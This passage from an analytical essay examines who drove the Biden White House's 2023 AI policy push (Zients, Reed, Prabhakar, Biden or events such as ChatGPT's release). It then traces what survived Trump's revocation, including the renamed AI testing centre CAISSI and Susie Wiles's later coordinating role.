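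Zients next appears in the record on 12 September 2024, at a White House meeting on the data centers and electricity that AI needs. The White House listed him first among the government participants, ahead of Raimondo, Reed and Sullivan. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, along with executives from power companies.

In May 2023 Zients and Reed had met some of the same companies to discuss testing and security. This time the subjects were clean energy, construction permits and skilled workers. The administration announced a task force on AI data centres, led by the National Economic Council, the National Security Council and the deputy chief of staff's office. The Energy Department would help developers reuse closed coal sites, and the Army Corps of Engineers would identify existing permits that could speed up construction.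 The White House argued that building the data centres in the United States would create jobs and help keep AI safe and secure. The announcement does not record what Zients said or whether he proposed any of the measures.

In December, with 42 days left in Biden's term, Zients sent staff a memo asking them to "sprint to the finish line". Axios, which obtained the memo, reported that he wanted to secure Biden's legacy by confirming judges and spending money that Congress had already approved. He mentioned AI briefly, promising "announcements to come on everything from climate to conservation to AI and more". Axios added that Zients and Reed had taken a special interest in AI policy and had worked to persuade companies to sign the voluntary commitments.

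One such announcement came on 14 January 2025, when Biden issued an order on AI infrastructure. *Biden to issue executive order to bolster AI infrastructure in the US* (Nagle, 2025) reported that the Defense and Energy Departments each had to identify at least three federal sites where companies could bid for leases to build data centres. Tarun Chhabra, the White House coordinator for technology and national security, presented the order to reporters. The order followed naturally from the September meeting, but Nagle's report does not mention Zients, and the December memo did not specify which AI announcements he meant.

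### The revocation and what survived it

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 six days later, on his first day back in office. That week he ordered officials to review the policies that came from it and gave OMB 60 days to revise its memoranda. OMB later replaced its guidance, including M-24-10, with two new memoranda, which GAO describes as meant to accelerate agencies' use and purchase of AI.

Three months earlier, Brad Carson, a former Obama administration official who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had told Axios (2024) that it wouldn't make sense for the next president to "start from scratch". Axios expected agencies to have carried out most of the order by the time a new administration arrived. That was true of the reports, pilot projects and hiring, which revocation could not undo, but much less true of anything that needed a president's continuing support,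 such as the reports from AI developers.

The government's AI testing centre survived in an altered form. Revoking the order did not abolish it because the order's text had not created it. Raimondo had announced it as the US AI Safety Institute two days after Biden signed the order, to help carry out the order. By October 2024 the institute had agreements with two leading developers and had begun testing major models before their release.

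The US center for AI safety has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes an office in poor shape. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been filling in. The center has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

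In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be softened to suit the technology industry, while others thought that being nearer the president might bring it more influence and money. Both outcomes are possible. CAISSI's independence matters more now than it did in 2024 because the centre has a part in the administration's system for testing the most advanced models before release. Outsiders can hardly judge that independence while the reports stay unpublished.

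In September 2026 Trump asked the leading AI companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor whether they comply.

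## Who drove the policy: the chief of staff, his deputy, the president or events

Officials who worked on Biden's AI policy agree that it sped up in the spring of 2023, but some credit Zients and others credit his deputy Bruce Reed, the science adviser Arati Prabhakar or Biden himself. ChatGPT might also have had much the same effect on any White House.

### Zients as "accelerator"

The evidence that Zients drove the policy comes mainly from what officials told Diamond in June 2023. Several people familiar with the work credited him with the faster pace, and one senior official called him an "accelerator". Diamond wrote that Zients's office steered the regular meetings of senior officials on AI. Prabhakar, who ran a different office, agreed that "people are moving faster than they normally do" but did not say who was responsible.

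Describing Zients as an accelerator is plausible, given that he repaired HealthCare.gov, but it means only that he sped up work already under way. None of the officials Diamond quoted said that Zients came up with the voluntary commitments or the executive order, or that he decided what went into them.

### Reed as author

Politico's 2023 profile of Reed gives the deputy a larger role, saying that Biden and Zients put him in charge of AI strategy and that he led the creation of the order. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* credits him with leading the government-wide effort behind both the commitments and the order. Common Sense Media was announcing a new hire, but its account fits the other evidence. Reed chaired the 2023 meetings and later the White House AI Council, and his office worked with the companies on their pledges.

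Reed also had his own relationship with Biden, so he probably depended on the chief of staff for access to the president much less than most White House aides did. In the House Oversight Committee's *Interview of Bruce Reed* (2025), Reed recalled that Klain, a friend and neighbour, had recommended him for a job as Biden's speechwriter in early 1987. Reed stayed with Al Gore instead, but later spent almost three years as Biden's chief of staff in the vice president's office. During the 2020 campaign he sat next to Biden in the van, on some days for 400 or 500 miles.

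Reed's presence can't explain the change of pace in 2023, because he had also been a deputy chief of staff under Klain, with technology policy in his portfolio and AI at the bottom of his list.

### Biden and the ChatGPT demonstration

Several officials date the change in Biden to a demonstration in the Oval Office. According to Diamond, an aide asked ChatGPT to summarize *New Jersey v. Delaware*, a Supreme Court case about rights to the Delaware River, and turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. Biden had recently joked to Springsteen that the case gave Delaware a claim to the singer. Zients, Reed and Prabhakar were there.

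In Prabhakar's own account, in TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), the chatbot also explained the case to a first grader and wrote a legal brief. Biden then asked how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing and what the risks were, "and you know, then we were off to the races", she said. Diamond places the meeting in early April 2023 and WIRED in March. Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, also give April and add that Biden saw deepfake videos of himself.

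Prabhakar's demonstration probably strengthened a decision that was already forming. According to Diamond, Biden ended the meeting by reminding his aides that AI should be a top priority, which had already been clear in the West Wing for weeks. TIME gives the meeting more weight and suggests that the order might not have happened without Prabhakar.

It may have had more influence on the contents of the order. Boak and O'Brien report that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labelling and watermarking. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and he worried about scammers calling older people in a relative's voice. The order covered labelling, and no other provision has such a clear account of how one person's reaction became policy.

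Biden also stayed interested in AI. His science advisers and his cabinet each discussed it at two meetings, and he told advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. He and Reed watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI at Camp David, and Reed said afterwards that Biden "saw plenty more to worry about".

The reports of Biden's instructions to his staff do not show whether the urgency began with him or with Zients. In June 2023 Zients told Diamond, as his own view, that "we have to act decisively and with speed and pull every lever we have". In November he told ABC News that Biden had "directed his team to move fast and pull every lever". Zients may have been repeating Biden's words in June, or attributing his own to Biden in November. Landers and Barr also relay a White House official's account that Biden told his advisers to take the time they needed,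 though he could have wanted both speed and care.

Credit for White House work also tends to go to senior people. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities* (2023), Biden said that he and Harris had convened the AI chief executives in May, although he had only dropped in on that meeting. At the signing ceremony, he thanked Harris and Schumer by name, but not Reed, Prabhakar, Barack Obama or Zients, who was there, according to the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023). Presidents usually save such thanks for elected officials and guests, so the omission is weak evidence of who did the work.

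### Obama and the specialists

Obama's aides told Landers and Barr that he had helped draft the AI policy, but the activities they described were closer to advising and lobbying. He pressed industry leaders on national security and bias, discussed regulation with Schumer and other congressional leaders, and consulted academics and advocates. He and Biden also talked about AI over lunch in June. Zients called Obama's advice "critical", but he said this in a press statement praising a former president. Obama may have made companies and Congress more willing to accept the policy. The article doesn't show that he wrote any of the policy or set its timetable.

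Lower-ranking specialists did more of the detailed work, and their role has caused more argument. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to trace how Ben Buchanan joined the White House. Jason Matheny hired him to help craft AI policy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank where both had worked. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow experts from universities and think tanks.

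At the time, CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies that there were "reasonable concerns" that such fellows were shaping policy for their organizations' funders. He claimed that large AI companies were influencing the administration from the inside to hold back competitors.

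Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The records support him on one point, showing that Georgetown paid his salary but the federal government reimbursed it every month. The chip controls, which the Examiner treats as his main achievement, also fit Cruz's theory poorly, because Buchanan's CSET colleagues had proposed export restrictions in 2020, before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

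Cruz has a better point about recruitment. If one foundation pays for much of the expertise in a new field, the government will tend to hire people whose views that foundation likes, even if nobody orders it to. That could have affected the substance of Biden's AI policy, but it would not explain why the work sped up in 2023, because Buchanan and Matheny had arrived in 2021.

### Would another chief of staff have moved as fast?

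OpenAI released ChatGPT about ten weeks before Zients took over and GPT-4, a much stronger model, about five weeks after. Comparing his term with Klain's therefore cannot separate Zients's influence from that of events. Klain was still chief of staff for the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and there is no sign of a similar push on AI in that time, but those weeks included Christmas and preparations for the State of the Union, and public alarm was still growing.

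Other governments were acting too. Britain had called a summit on AI safety for early November 2023, and China had already set some rules. The European Union is a poor comparison because it began work on its law well before ChatGPT. Most of the leading American companies were asking for regulation, which would have made any chief of staff's job easier. The summit may also have determined the date of the order. Harris said at the signing that she was leaving for Britain the next day, and it would have been awkward to arrive without a policy.

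Some kind of executive order on AI was likely under any competent chief of staff, but Zients may have sped it up, perhaps by a few months. That mattered because the order's one-year deadlines fell at the end of October 2024. If Biden had signed it twelve weeks later, they would have fallen after he left office.

Reed worked in Zients's office, so it matters less than it might seem which of them deserves the credit. One man could set the pace while the other ran the meetings and settled the text, and according to Politico, Zients helped give Reed the job. They would be rivals for the credit only if Reed had the work moving before Zients took an interest, or if Zients overruled him on something important, and no published account shows either. When reporters write that "the chief of staff's office" steered the policy, they could mean either man.

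### How far to trust the witnesses

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were working for Biden and promoting the policy when they spoke. The official who called Zients an "accelerator" was anonymous, as was the one who briefed reporters on the order the day before the signing. Boak and O'Brien say the White House required anonymity for that briefing. Prabhakar told TIME about her own demonstration, and an Obama aide told ABC News about Obama.

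The officials may still have been telling the truth. Their accounts agree on the basic facts, such as who attended the demonstration and who chaired the meetings, and journalists could check some of those. The accounts are much weaker evidence of who or what drove the policy. An official who praised the boss in June 2023 could not know what would have happened under a different boss, and had little reason to raise the question publicly.

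Reed's 2025 interview took place under stricter conditions. The committee's lawyers warned him that he could be prosecuted for knowingly false statements, including pretending not to remember. The committee was interested in who made decisions because it was investigating Biden's health and whether aides had acted without his authority, rather than AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Bruce Reed blames Biden poor debate performance on stutter* (2025) reported that Klain also gave the committee an interview. Asking these witnesses about AI under the same conditions would be more useful than another round of press interviews.

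### The same office under Susie Wiles

Trump's second White House offers a comparison. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*, published in December 2026, calls Susie Wiles the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months, when she was chief of staff and coordinated the departments and agencies working on AI. Stephen Miller replaced her on 9 November, according to Whisnant's *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* (2026), and within about a month The Information was reporting a gap in AI and cyber policy.

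Her role had some formal basis. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told three departments to consult the chief of staff when deciding which AI models needed special treatment because of their hacking abilities. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* singled out that provision as important. Biden's order, by contrast, had left his chief of staff off the AI Council.

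The episode suggests that a chief of staff can hold together a policy scattered across many agencies, but that the arrangement may not outlast the person. But the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, left in the same month as Wiles, reportedly at Miller's urging (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). The June order had named his office as the channel for the chief of staff's advice, so both offices in that arrangement changed hands within two weeks. Trump had also begun giving responsibility for AI to other people before Wiles left. In early October, Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported on a new group under the director of national intelligence that included Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

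Wiles's example can't show what Zients did, including whether he coordinated the agencies himself or left that to Reed, because she served a different president and dealt with far more capable models. If anything, it supports the case that events drove policy. Wiles had been chief of staff since January 2025, but The Information dates her dominance over AI only to the spring of 2026, as the administration struggled with what the newest models could do.

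### Records that could settle it

The best evidence would be the White House's own records. Dated drafts of the order, with each office's comments, would show where the text stalled and who resolved the disagreements. Zients's calendar and emails would show how much time he spent on AI, and memos to Biden would show which disputes reached him and who brought them. Records from December 2022 and January 2023 might be the most useful. If Reed or Prabhakar was already planning an executive order then, Zients inherited the project. If there was no plan until March, the case that Zients drove the policy is stronger, but so is the case that GPT-4's release did.

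The Presidential Records Act of 1978 keeps such papers closed to public requests for five years after a president leaves office, so Biden's are closed until 20 January 2030. It also lets a departing president restrict some categories, including confidential advice from his aides, for up to twelve years. The memos that matter most could therefore stay closed until January 2037, and archivists often take years to process requests after that.

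Researchers can already request some records under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers the Commerce Department and OMB. Those agencies' files should include messages from the chief of staff's office about drafts and deadlines. Agencies can withhold internal deliberations, and often do, but the dates and senders alone would give some indication of whether Zients or Reed was pressing the agencies to finish their work.
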